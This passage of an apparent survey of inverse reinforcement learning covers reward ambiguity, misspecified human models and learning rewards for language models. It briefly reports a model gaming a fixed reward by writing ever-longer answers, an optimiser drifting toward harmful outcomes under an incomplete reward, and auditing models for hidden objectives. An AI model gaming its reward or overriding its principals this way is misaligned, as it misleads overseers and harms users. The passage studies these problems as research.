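Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that this does not help here, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward.

If a pair fits, applying its planner to its reward gives the policy, and this takes very little extra code. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few lines of code also turn the policy into an indifferent agent, or into a greedy one that gets a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and looks only as far ahead as the next reward. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any pair can be. The contrary agent is nearly as simple as the true one because they differ by only two minus signs.

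A realistic description of a person is probably more complex than the empty ones. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the strength of each such bias in every situation. It would also need a definition of bias, and people's judgements about what counts as one vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

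This last step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. The argument from the minus signs does not depend on it and is enough to show that simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the opposite. Both arguments depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has a one-letter name. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not fix the simplicity rule.

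### Assumptions that separate wants from mistakes

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from observing behaviour. Every reply to their argument includes assumptions of this kind.

One possibility is to examine how the agent makes its decisions. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she stays in the hand. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his betting shows that he has the better hand. If her decision procedure uses only her cards, she wants the money, and if it uses only Bob's betting, she wants him to win. But an observer would need to know which parts of Alice's brain represent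 the cards, which is itself a hard problem.

A second reply is to build in findings from psychology. Skalse and Abate list models of people who dislike risk and of people who discount hyperbolically, meaning they are more impatient about the near future than the distant future. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) generalises this approach by letting the researcher fix some parts of the planner and infer the rest from behaviour. For example, a researcher studying doctors could fix what counts as a good outcome, then estimate how flexible each doctor's decisions are and how optimistic their beliefs are. This avoids the impossibility result without assuming perfect rationality, but the estimates are only as good as the parts the researcher fixed.

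Data from many people can also reveal a bias that one person's choices would hide. One buyer's offer for a box of chocolates does not show whether their social security number affected it, but comparing offers from a few hundred buyers does. The learner still has to assume that the number is irrelevant to how much they value the chocolate. Without such assumptions, data from more people does not help, because the learner can explain the same choices by reversing the sign of everyone's reward and assuming that they all minimize it.

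*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* proposes to learn the biases from tasks whose reward is known. 

The 2019 paper assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator is trying to do in some tasks, and uses those tasks to find out how well the demonstrator does it and what mistakes they make. If people who need the charger walk towards it, the learner can rule out the contrary planner. If they walk elsewhere when they need something else, it can also rule out the indifferent one. The learner then has to assume that the demonstrator has the same habits in tasks whose reward it does not know. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, note that in the 2019 experiments this approach did only slightly better than assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which the researchers blamed on their unreliable neural-network planner.

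### The errors each model tolerates

If no model of a person will be exactly right, we need to know how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the three standard models, assuming unlimited data. The weaker of their two tests requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

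| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the demonstrator takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong $\alpha$, and some others with no simple description | A wrong $\alpha$ |

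When the demonstrator makes mistakes, assuming it is Boltzmann-rational distorts the inferred reward less than assuming it is optimal. Suppose the corridor robot steps the wrong way 10% of the time on every square, however much reward the mistake loses. A learner that assumes $\beta=1$ infers that right beats left by 2.2 everywhere, when the true margins are 0.81, 1.71 and 0.9. It still infers that the robot should always go right, but not that a mistake on square 2 loses the most reward. If the robot is Boltzmann-rational and the learner only has $\beta$ wrong, all the inferred margins are off by the same factor, so their ranking is still correct.

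Even this model fails if the demonstrator usually chooses a worse action, which a maximum causal entropy demonstrator can do. Suppose one door leads to a reward of 1 and a room with a single exit, and a second door leads to a reward of 0.5 and a room with ten equally good exits. With $\alpha=1$ and no discounting, the ten exits add $\log 10=2.3$ to the second door's value for this demonstrator, who takes that door 86% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the second door has the higher reward.

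None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This is a serious problem in practice, because designers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and published estimates of how people discount vary widely.

### A short-sighted robot at a fork

Suppose a robot stands at a fork and cannot turn back after choosing a branch. One branch leads in one step to a small battery worth 1, and the other leads in four steps to a charger worth 4. The robot's discount factor is 0.5, so at the fork the battery is worth 0.5 and the charger is worth $0.5^4\times4=0.25$. If the robot is Boltzmann-rational with $\beta=4$, it chooses the battery 73% of the time.

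The learner knows $\beta$ and the value of the battery, and works out the value of the charger from this percentage. The answer depends on the discount factor it assumes:

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the charger |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 4.00 |
| 0.51 | 3.84 |
| 0.6 | 2.70 |
| 0.7 | 1.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 infers that the charger is worth slightly less than the battery. If it then uses that discount factor to plan for the robot, the robot will fetch the battery, worth 0.9 at the fork, instead of the charger, worth 2.62.

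In this example, a small error in the discount factor causes only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate expected this to usually be true, but left the question open.

### When a tiny error is enough

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied the effect of wrong assumptions about the demonstrator, using their 0-to-1 measure of how differently two rewards rank policies. A reward that makes all policies equally good is 0.5 away from any other. They proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, no learner using a standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5.

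The fork did not show this because the learner had only one number to find. When it has more to find, shaping again causes trouble, even if the assumed discount factor is only slightly wrong. Suppose two robots with a discount factor of 0.89 can each go straight to their destination, for a total reward of 0, or make a two-step detour. The detour gives the first robot 1 and then nothing, and the second 891 and then −1,000. Both robots take the detour because it is worth 1 to each of them, but at a discount factor of 0.9 the second robot's detour would be worth −9. A learner that assumes 0.9 returns the same answer for both robots, and that answer will serve at least one of them badly.

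The same happens if the learner is wrong about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate imagine a grid with a slippery floor, where the command "right" moves the robot straight right or diagonally right, up or down, with equal probability, and the other commands slip in the same way. These two rewards would then produce the same behaviour:

| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
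| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Both reward functions give an average reward of 1 for the command "right" and −1 for "left". On a firm floor, where every move goes in the commanded direction, the first favors going right and the second favors going left. A learner that assumes the floor is firm will therefore get the preferred direction backwards for one of them.

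A third result is that small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable when the learner estimates it from a sample, can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In any model where behaviour changes continuously with the reward, including both noisy models, two policies can be arbitrarily similar while their rewards are almost the maximum distance apart. In the two-square corridor, a maximum causal entropy robot goes right 50.2% of the time if its reward for each step on the charger is 0.01, and 49.8% of the time if it is −0.01. Ruling out tiny rewards does not solve the problem, because adding the same large shaping term to both rewards makes them large without changing the behaviour.

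These two robots have only weak preferences about where they go, so mistaking one for the other does little harm in the corridor. Errors about rare actions are more worrying. Suppose a driver scrapes the kerb once in a thousand decisions and hits a cyclist once in a million. With $\alpha=1$, the learner infers penalties of 6.9 and 13.8 relative to normal driving. If an error in the data swapped the two frequencies, no probability would change by more than 0.1 percentage points, but the learner would conclude that scraping the kerb is worse than hitting a cyclist.

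Like the theorems about changed environments, these results describe the worst case, and ruling out odd rewards may help. For example, Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition is known to give any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer affects which policies are best. But the demonstrator's actual reward has to satisfy the restriction, and behaviour alone may not show whether it does.

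### When irrational behaviour is more informative

Chan and colleagues studied more ordinary cases by simulation. With real people they could not have checked the answers, since nobody has an independent record of a person's true reward. They produced each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation:

| Part changed | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Random mistakes |
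| Transition probabilities | Optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control |
| Size of rewards | Stronger reactions to losses than to gains |
| Sum of rewards over time | Concern only for the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

They first calculated the exact Bayesian posterior after up to 30 observed steps in 20 small random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. When the learner knew the bias, every type of bias except the distorted reaction to gains and losses had at least one strength at which the demonstrator revealed more about the reward than a perfectly rational one did. Strong optimism was the most informative.

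In the three-square corridor, flawless robots with the rewards $(0,0,1)$ and $(0.8,0,1)$ both walk to the charger if their discount factor is 0.9. If it is 0.5, the first still walks there from square 1, but the second stays in square 1, because staying gives a discounted total reward of 1.6 and walking gives 1.3. A learner that uses the correct factor of 0.5 can tell the two robots apart after one step from square 1, but one that assumes 0.9 wrongly infers from the second robot's behavior that the reward in square 1 is at least 90% of the reward at the charger.

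Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and the learner had to work out which of four rewards the driver had. They varied how many steps ahead the driver planned:

| Steps planned ahead | Information gained (maximum 1.39) | Similarity of inferred and true weights (maximum 1) | Return from planning with the inferred reward (normalised) |
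|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly whatever their reward, so watching them revealed almost nothing about it. Among short-sighted drivers, those who cared a lot about speed left the road to overtake, while the rest merged. The last column varies much less than the others because a wrong reward has little effect when every reward leads to similar driving. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate, which would be another form of the teaching that cooperative IRL encourages.

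### The cost of assuming rationality

The results reversed when the learner assumed the demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational, whatever the demonstrator's true bias. The learner often did worse than if it had kept its prior and ignored the demonstrations.

In the fork example, a demonstration can make the learner's estimate of the reward less accurate. Suppose the learner thinks the charger is equally likely to be worth 1 or 4, and assumes the robot has a discount factor of 0.9. It expects the robot to choose the battery 73% of the time if the charger is worth 1, but only 0.1% of the time if it is worth 4. After seeing the short-sighted robot choose the battery once, the learner lowers its probability that the charger is worth 4, the true value, from 50% to 0.1%.

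However, a learner that knew the type of bias but had its strength wrong often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped, such as steep discounting for a demonstrator who planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. These findings do not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorems, because the learner in these tests had a short list of simple rewards to choose from. They are a good reason to model the most obvious biases, even roughly. But the researchers knew which biases they had simulated, and real people have several at once, some of them undiscovered.

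### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling the biases at all. They ask only for an upper limit $\epsilon_k$ on how much each demonstrator $k$ loses compared with the best policy. A candidate reward survives if it keeps every demonstrator within their limit:

$$\max_{\pi}V_R(\pi)-V_R(\pi_k)\le\epsilon_k\qquad\text{for every demonstrator } k$$

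The left-hand side is the loss that Lazzati and colleagues use as a compatibility score, applied here to several demonstrators at once. With rewards on a fixed scale, these conditions are linear, so a learner in a small environment can use linear programming. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of rewards that meet the conditions, and it is sure to shrink the set if the demonstrator tries enough new actions and their limit is tight enough.

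If the limits are correct, Kim and colleagues guarantee a good result in two situations. The first is when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the missing expert. If the mixture's distribution over states and actions differs from the expert's by a total of 0.05 and its average limit is 0.1, the expert loses at most 0.15 under any surviving reward. The second is when every seriously wrong reward would put at least one demonstrator over their limit, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal.

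They tested both on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. In one version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each knew only one portal, and a different one. The scores show how much the true best policy loses under the learned reward, so lower is better:

| Demonstrators | Limits on losses | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing knowledge, 1 demonstrator | 0.428 | 0.594 |
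| Increasing knowledge, 20 demonstrators | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One portal each, 1 demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each, 20 demonstrators | 0.043 | 0.550 |

In the last row, 19 of the 20 demonstrators ignore any given portal. Maximum entropy IRL pools their behaviour and tends to give common behaviour a higher reward, so it learns little from the one who knows to use the portal. Ranking the demonstrators from worst to best, as T-REX does, would not help much, since they are all about equally good.

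A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one arithmetic tool correctly and made errors with the other four. The learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above one with at most one error 64% of the time when learned from one demonstrator and 75% when learned from all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

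The limits serve as a normative assumption. A researcher who assumes that a demonstrator loses little rules out the contrary robot, which loses as much as possible. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, while loose limits allow too many rewards. A constant reward always satisfies the limits. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the rewards that remain, the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be much worse. When nobody knows the right limits, they suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking the results. In the grid experiment, the limits were the same for everyone and at least one demonstrator knew about each portal. If every demonstrator overlooked a shortcut, the data would contain no evidence of it.

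## What the difficulties imply for learning human objectives from behaviour

A researcher who infers a chess player's reward can check the result by training an agent on it and counting the agent's wins. Most of the experiments above allowed a similar check, because the researchers had chosen the demonstrator's reward themselves or, as in ice hockey, at least knew the rules. There is no such score for a person's life, so a researcher who infers what a person wants needs another way to check the result.

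### A doctor's prescriptions

Imagine a software assistant that watches a family doctor treat sore throats and then drafts prescriptions on the doctor's behalf. Antibiotics help if the infection is bacterial. If it is viral, they only cause side effects and encourage resistant bacteria. Let $p$ be the chance of a bacterial infection, $M$ the harm of leaving one untreated and $U$ the harm of an unnecessary course. Prescribing is worthwhile if

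$$pM>(1-p)U$$

The assistant finds that the doctor starts to prescribe when the recorded symptoms imply a 20% chance of bacterial infection. At that point $0.2M=0.8U$, so the assistant infers that the doctor considers a missed infection four times as bad as an unnecessary course. But there are other explanations:

| Why the doctor prescribes at a recorded 20% | $M/U$ | How the assistant could help |
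|---|---|---|
| The doctor agrees with the recorded chance | 4 | Prescribe at 20% |
| The doctor sees signs of illness that the record omits, which raise the chance to 40% | 1.5 | Ask what the doctor can see |
| The doctor wrongly believes the chance is 40% | 1.5 | Tell the doctor the true figure |
| The doctor expects a complaint after every refusal, and minds it half as much as an unnecessary course | 1.5 | Find out whether avoiding complaints is one of the doctor's own aims |

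The record leaves out some of what the doctor saw. To interpret each choice, the assistant also has to guess what the doctor believed and what pressures the doctor was under. *Data for IRL*, an essay from a summer research programme, lists missing features, wrong beliefs and social norms among the reasons IRL can misread people.

Next, the assistant has to turn the choices into a reward. The doctor may want to cure patients or to follow the official guideline. Both aims lead to the same prescriptions until the guideline changes, just as the charger reward and the command reward led to the same steps until the technician reversed the motor. The standard remedy is to watch the same person under different conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses how to choose those conditions to minimise the number of demonstrations the expert must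 give, which makes sense when changing the environment is easier than collecting another demonstration. A clinic cannot change how infections behave. It could give the doctor invented cases, but doctors may take more risks with invented patients than with real ones.

The record of a visit also ends when the patient leaves, while some results of treatment, such as the spread of resistant bacteria, may take years to appear. A short record can fit several goals, and *Data for IRL* gives an example of a short stretch of a path that is consistent with six. The doctor also had hundreds of drugs and doses to choose from, and the assistant has to guess which of them the doctor considered. Ten years of records may also mix several sets of priorities, since people's values change over time and differ between an ordinary week and an epidemic.

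If the assistant tests its answer against a measurable outcome, such as the share of patients who recover within a week, that choice assumes that recovery matters most, although the doctor also cares about side effects, costs and patients' wishes. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes the general problem that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. The doctor will catch many errors by reviewing the drafts, but not an overestimated chance of infection, because the doctor makes the same mistake.

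### Uncertain machines and human mistakes

Stuart Russell and his colleagues think the answer is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, instead of giving it a fixed objective. The machine should then treat people's behaviour as evidence of what they want, as the robot does in cooperative IRL. Hadfield-Menell's thesis, which Russell co-supervised, shows that this uncertainty gives a machine a reason to seek supervision.

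Suppose the assistant is considering a change to the doctor's usual prescription. The change is worth 10 if the assistant has understood the doctor's aims and −10 if it has not. The assistant can make the change itself or show it to the doctor, who can reject it without loss.

| Assistant's confidence | Acts alone | Asks a doctor who is always right | Asks a doctor who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
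| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

An assistant that is 60% confident should ask even a fallible doctor, but at 95% confidence it should ask only if the doctor is wrong less than 5% of the time. The argument for supervision therefore holds only while the assistant is unsure, and a learner with a wrong model of the doctor can become very confident in a wrong answer. Hadfield-Menell finds a related problem in a robot that takes orders. The robot can improve on the person's own decisions only by sometimes disobeying, but if its model omits something the person cares about, it will keep making bad choices however long it learns.

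The alignment researcher Paul Christiano considers learning from behaviour promising, but objects that it treats people as rational agents with some imperfections added. He argues that if we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, we still wouldn't know how to derive even a rough account of what the person wants.

In the prescription example, a perfect predictor would predict that the doctor prescribes at a recorded 20% without needing the reason. More data would make it a better copy of the doctor, mistakes included. To do better than the doctor, the assistant has to decide which of the doctor's habits are mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't help with that, as Armstrong and Mindermann's proof also implies. Christiano therefore considers the model of human error the main part of the problem. He doubts that it is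 any easier to write down than a full model of human behaviour, and suspects that cognitive science may eventually show that the question was not well defined.

Russell's position has some good defences. People agree that many actions are mistakes, and Chan and colleagues found that even a rough model of a known bias can help a lot. Besides watching, the assistant can tell the doctor the true chance of infection and see whether the prescriptions change. One reader of Christiano's essay suggested that in unclear cases the machine should fall back on protecting the person's ability to choose, even if the person then gets somewhat less of what they want. A commenter on *Data for IRL* was more sceptical and expected other feedback, such as comparisons, to work better than demonstrations if researchers learn rewards at all.

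I̶n̶ ̶p̶r̶i̶n̶c̶i̶p̶l̶e̶

The two positions are compatible. A machine can be uncertain about both a person's aims and their mistakes, and it then has good reason to keep asking. But if Christiano is right, watching people will never remove that uncertainty, and the machine will depend most on their judgement in the cases where it is least reliable.

### Narrow and ambitious goals

Christiano accepts that simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains. He suggests that they can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. In *ambitious vs narrow value learning*, he distinguishes two aims that researchers often treat as one. A narrow learner learns the goals a person is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner learns what the person wants in the very long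 run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow.

According to Christiano, most practitioners want only narrow learning and do not regard ambitious learning as a research goal, even in the long term. One objection is that a sufficiently capable machine will make long-term plans that are much better than ours, and a list of short-term goals does not specify which plans we would want.

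Christiano thinks narrow learning can achieve more than this suggests. People have clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their machines and understanding their own wishes better, and a machine could pursue these with all its ability without knowing what its users ultimately value. It could also help people reason with fewer errors, and the conclusions they reached could then define their values, which is one answer to Petersen's problem. People with capable assistants might also carry out very sophisticated plans through a series of short-term goals.

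This defence relies on the machine reliably learning a concept like "meaningful control", which is itself difficult. For example, a doctor who approves every draft without reading it has formal control but not meaningful control. Christiano expects narrow learning to make controlling advanced AI much simpler, but says that nobody yet understands the relationship very well. The best results for IRL so far, such as the routes in Google Maps, are narrow.

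### Optimising a slightly wrong reward

Even a narrow objective can cause harm if a machine optimizes it strongly enough. Suppose the doctor has ten minutes per patient to divide between examining and explaining. The true value of an appointment is the sum of the natural logarithms of the minutes spent on each. The clinic records examinations but not conversations, so the assistant infers a reward that contains only the examining term.

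| Minutes examining | Minutes explaining | Inferred reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 2.29 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 2.30 | −4.61 |

If the doctor currently talks for eight minutes, the assistant's first suggestions are improvements, and anyone who checked them would gain confidence in the reward. Later suggestions lower the true value. The last step raises the inferred reward by only 0.01 but lowers the true value by 4.6.

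Hadfield-Menell's thesis gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete objective leads to unlimited losses. The objective must omit something the person cares about, and that thing must compete for resources with what the objective includes, as explaining competes with examining here. The result also depends on how bad the worst outcomes are, so if a silent appointment were merely poor, the loss would be limited. As remedies, the thesis proposes letting people keep revising the objective and discouraging the machine from changing the world too much.

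A policy that copied the doctor would never have tried a silent appointment. The demonstrations are evidence only about the kinds of appointment the doctor gives, but an optimiser switches to another kind as soon as it finds one that scores higher.

### Rewards that fit the task

Zhou and Li (2024) argue in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that learners put too much weight on fitting the demonstrations. They define a task by its acceptable policies and call a reward task-aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. The expert does not have to be optimal under such a reward.

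For the sore throats, suppose that the doctor's current practice and a rapid test before treatment are both acceptable, but giving everyone antibiotics is not. The assistant is considering two rewards:

| Plan | Cures only | Cures and side effects | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 9.8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Antibiotics for everyone | 10 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Rapid test, then treatment | 9.7 | 8.5 | 0.3 |

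The reward for cures fits the demonstrations better than the reward that includes side effects, because the doctor loses 0.2 under the first and 0.5 under the second. A conventional learner would therefore choose the reward for cures and give everyone antibiotics, even though only the reward that includes side effects is task-aligned.

Zhou and Li's method, PAGAR, keeps every reward under which the expert does nearly as well as possible. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over this set $\mathcal R$:

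$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{R\in\mathcal R}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')-V_R(\pi)\Big]$$

In practice, PAGAR trains one policy to do well under the current reward and a second to show how much better the first could have done, while adjusting the reward to make the gap between them as large as possible. In the example, PAGAR chooses the rapid test, which loses at most 0.3.

Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule uses the same formula, but PAGAR also includes rewards that fit less well. The result depends on how poor a fit is allowed. If the assistant tolerated a loss of only 0.3 for the doctor, it would discard the reward that includes side effects and again give everyone antibiotics. If it tolerated almost any loss, the set would contain so many strange rewards that no plan could do well under all of them. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict limit and adjusting it according to the results.

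In their experiments, PAGAR outperformed standard imitation methods on complex tasks with few demonstrations and when the environment changed. They also prove that it finds an acceptable policy if the set contains a task-aligned reward and some policy does fairly well under all the rewards in the set. They expect these conditions to hold more easily when a task either succeeds or fails, as when a robot must reach a place and avoid obstacles. Medical care is rarely that simple. Adjusting the limit also requires someone to recognise an acceptable result, so the method still needs human judgement beyond the demonstrations.

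### Learning a reward from written answers

Researchers now try to learn human objectives from demonstrations mainly in language models. *Inverse-RLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) describes the problem in terms of IRL, where the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch et al., 2024) reformulates an IRL method as an extension of supervised fine-tuning that takes the whole sequence into account.

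Demonstrations are attractive because, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out, a program can check the answers to only a limited range of tasks, and good human comparisons are expensive and often inconsistent. *Escaping the Verifier* reports some of the largest gains over supervised training. Its critic compares the expert's and the model's answers to the same question and can declare a tie, which earns the model a smaller reward than fooling the critic. These are the results:

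| Task | Supervised training | Best other method without a checker | Reward from demonstrations | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics problems | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

The model for the number puzzle had 1.5 billion parameters, and the model for the other tasks had 7 billion. GPT-5 judged the poems.

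Some of the improvement comes from reasoning before answering, which plain supervised training on final answers does not teach. On the number puzzle, the new method solved 61.3% of problems when the model could write up to 4,096 tokens, but only 33.1% when the limit was 256, which is worse than supervised training. On the mathematics problems, supervised training did slightly worse than no training (44.2%), so the new method's gain of 8.2 percentage points over the best other method is a fairer measure than its gain of 15.2 over supervised training.

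Sun and van der Schaar warn that if experts or stronger models write the demonstrations, a critic may learn to recognise who wrote an answer rather than judge how good it is. They therefore used answers from a fine-tuned copy of the model as the good examples and answers from the original model as the bad ones.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limited what the critic could see. Their reward depends on eight named features of an answer, including its length and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 4,000 demonstrations, half for adults and half for children, and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to those of the original model, leaving out ties:

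| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 79.0% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% |
| Supervised, then the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward | 73.8% |
| Supervised, then preference training with the demonstrations as the better answers | 82.0% |
| Supervised, then the inferred reward | 85.8% |

The inferred reward was useful as a second step after supervised training but did not replace it. With 500 demonstrations, the second step raised the win rate from 57.9% to 65.5%. Maximising the ratings directly made the model worse than supervised training alone, which suggests that the demonstrations contained information about how to balance the features. Despite the paper's title, a language model, GPT-5.1, wrote these demonstrations, and another language model judged the results, so the experiment does not show how well the method recovers what people want.

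The researchers also saw what happens when a model optimises a fixed reward. The first version of their reward gave extra credit for length. They compared a model trained on that version throughout with one whose reward they kept updating to distinguish its latest answers from the demonstrations, which averaged 532 tokens:

| | Fixed reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average length after training | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
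| Chance that the reward ranks a demonstration above the model's answer | 8% | 54% |
| Win rate | 58.1% | 85.8% |

With the fixed reward, the model's answers started at 574 tokens and became longer and more rambling. By the end, the reward nearly always scored them above the experts' answers. When the researchers removed length from the features, the fixed reward did almost as well as the updated one (83.7% against 84.6%). But they knew to remove it only because they could inspect the weights and see the answers getting longer.

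Updating solves this problem, but the reward then describes only how the demonstrations differ from the model's current answers, and that difference shrinks as the model improves. The reward is a good training signal, but it does not give the designer a lasting account of what the demonstrator wants.

### Recovering the reward behind a trained model

Researchers have also applied IRL to language models to find out what objectives they learned in training. They can check the answer because they can choose the training reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models with a reward for avoiding toxic language, then tried to recover the reward from the models' outputs. The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model.

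The researchers then used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. These are the chances of a toxic continuation:

| Model | Before training | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The recovered reward worked about as well as the true one, although neither helped the larger model much. However, the learner received pairs of toxic and non-toxic answers, so the researchers had already told it what to look for. An auditor who suspects that a model has a hidden aim would not know which pairs to collect. The recovered reward was also ambiguous. Eight of the 60 rewards from one run classified sentences about equally well, but some strongly penalised toxic language while others mainly rewarded its absence. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because a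 designer can choose the reward that suits the application, but it is a drawback for an auditor trying to find out what the model actually learned.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, responded by inferring a distribution over rewards, as Bayesian IRL does. They divided the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the prior for the next. When they trained a model on the average reward after the first round, it avoided toxic words by repeating itself, losing the topic and breaking off mid-sentence. Training on the rewards from later rounds produced fluent answers and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward.

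The uncertainty also served as a warning, since it rose for texts unlike those in the training data. But a narrow distribution does not show that the inferred reward is correct, because a learner with the wrong features or the wrong model of behaviour can also produce one. Bou and colleagues knew the later rewards were good because they could compare them with the true reward.

### What a visible text history changes

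Learning from text avoids several of the difficulties that robots face. The learner can read the whole conversation and everything the model has written, so it does not need to estimate the state of the text. The transition probabilities are also known, because adding a token always has the same effect. The learner can therefore generate as many practice answers as it needs without exploring an unknown environment.

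Because that effect never changes, potential-based shaping does little harm if there is no discounting. But a designer also cannot use different dynamics to resolve the ambiguity, as one could by reversing a robot's motor. The advantages apply only while the model is just writing. An agent that searches the web or runs commands is once more acting in an environment that it sees only in part.

The other difficulties remain. The grade comes at the end of the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{2500}$ possible answers of 500 tokens, and the demonstrations contain one or a few for each question. Writers make mistakes, follow conventions and leave things out, and the learner still has to determine which of these to copy. If people compare answers instead of writing them, their comparisons may not account for what the model did where they couldn't see it.

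A text also does not reveal what its writer knew. Suppose a hospital trains a model on doctors' written replies to patients. A doctor who has examined a patient's lump can write that it is harmless. The training data includes the patient's question and the reply but not the examination, so the model may learn to give the same reassurance to patients nobody has examined.
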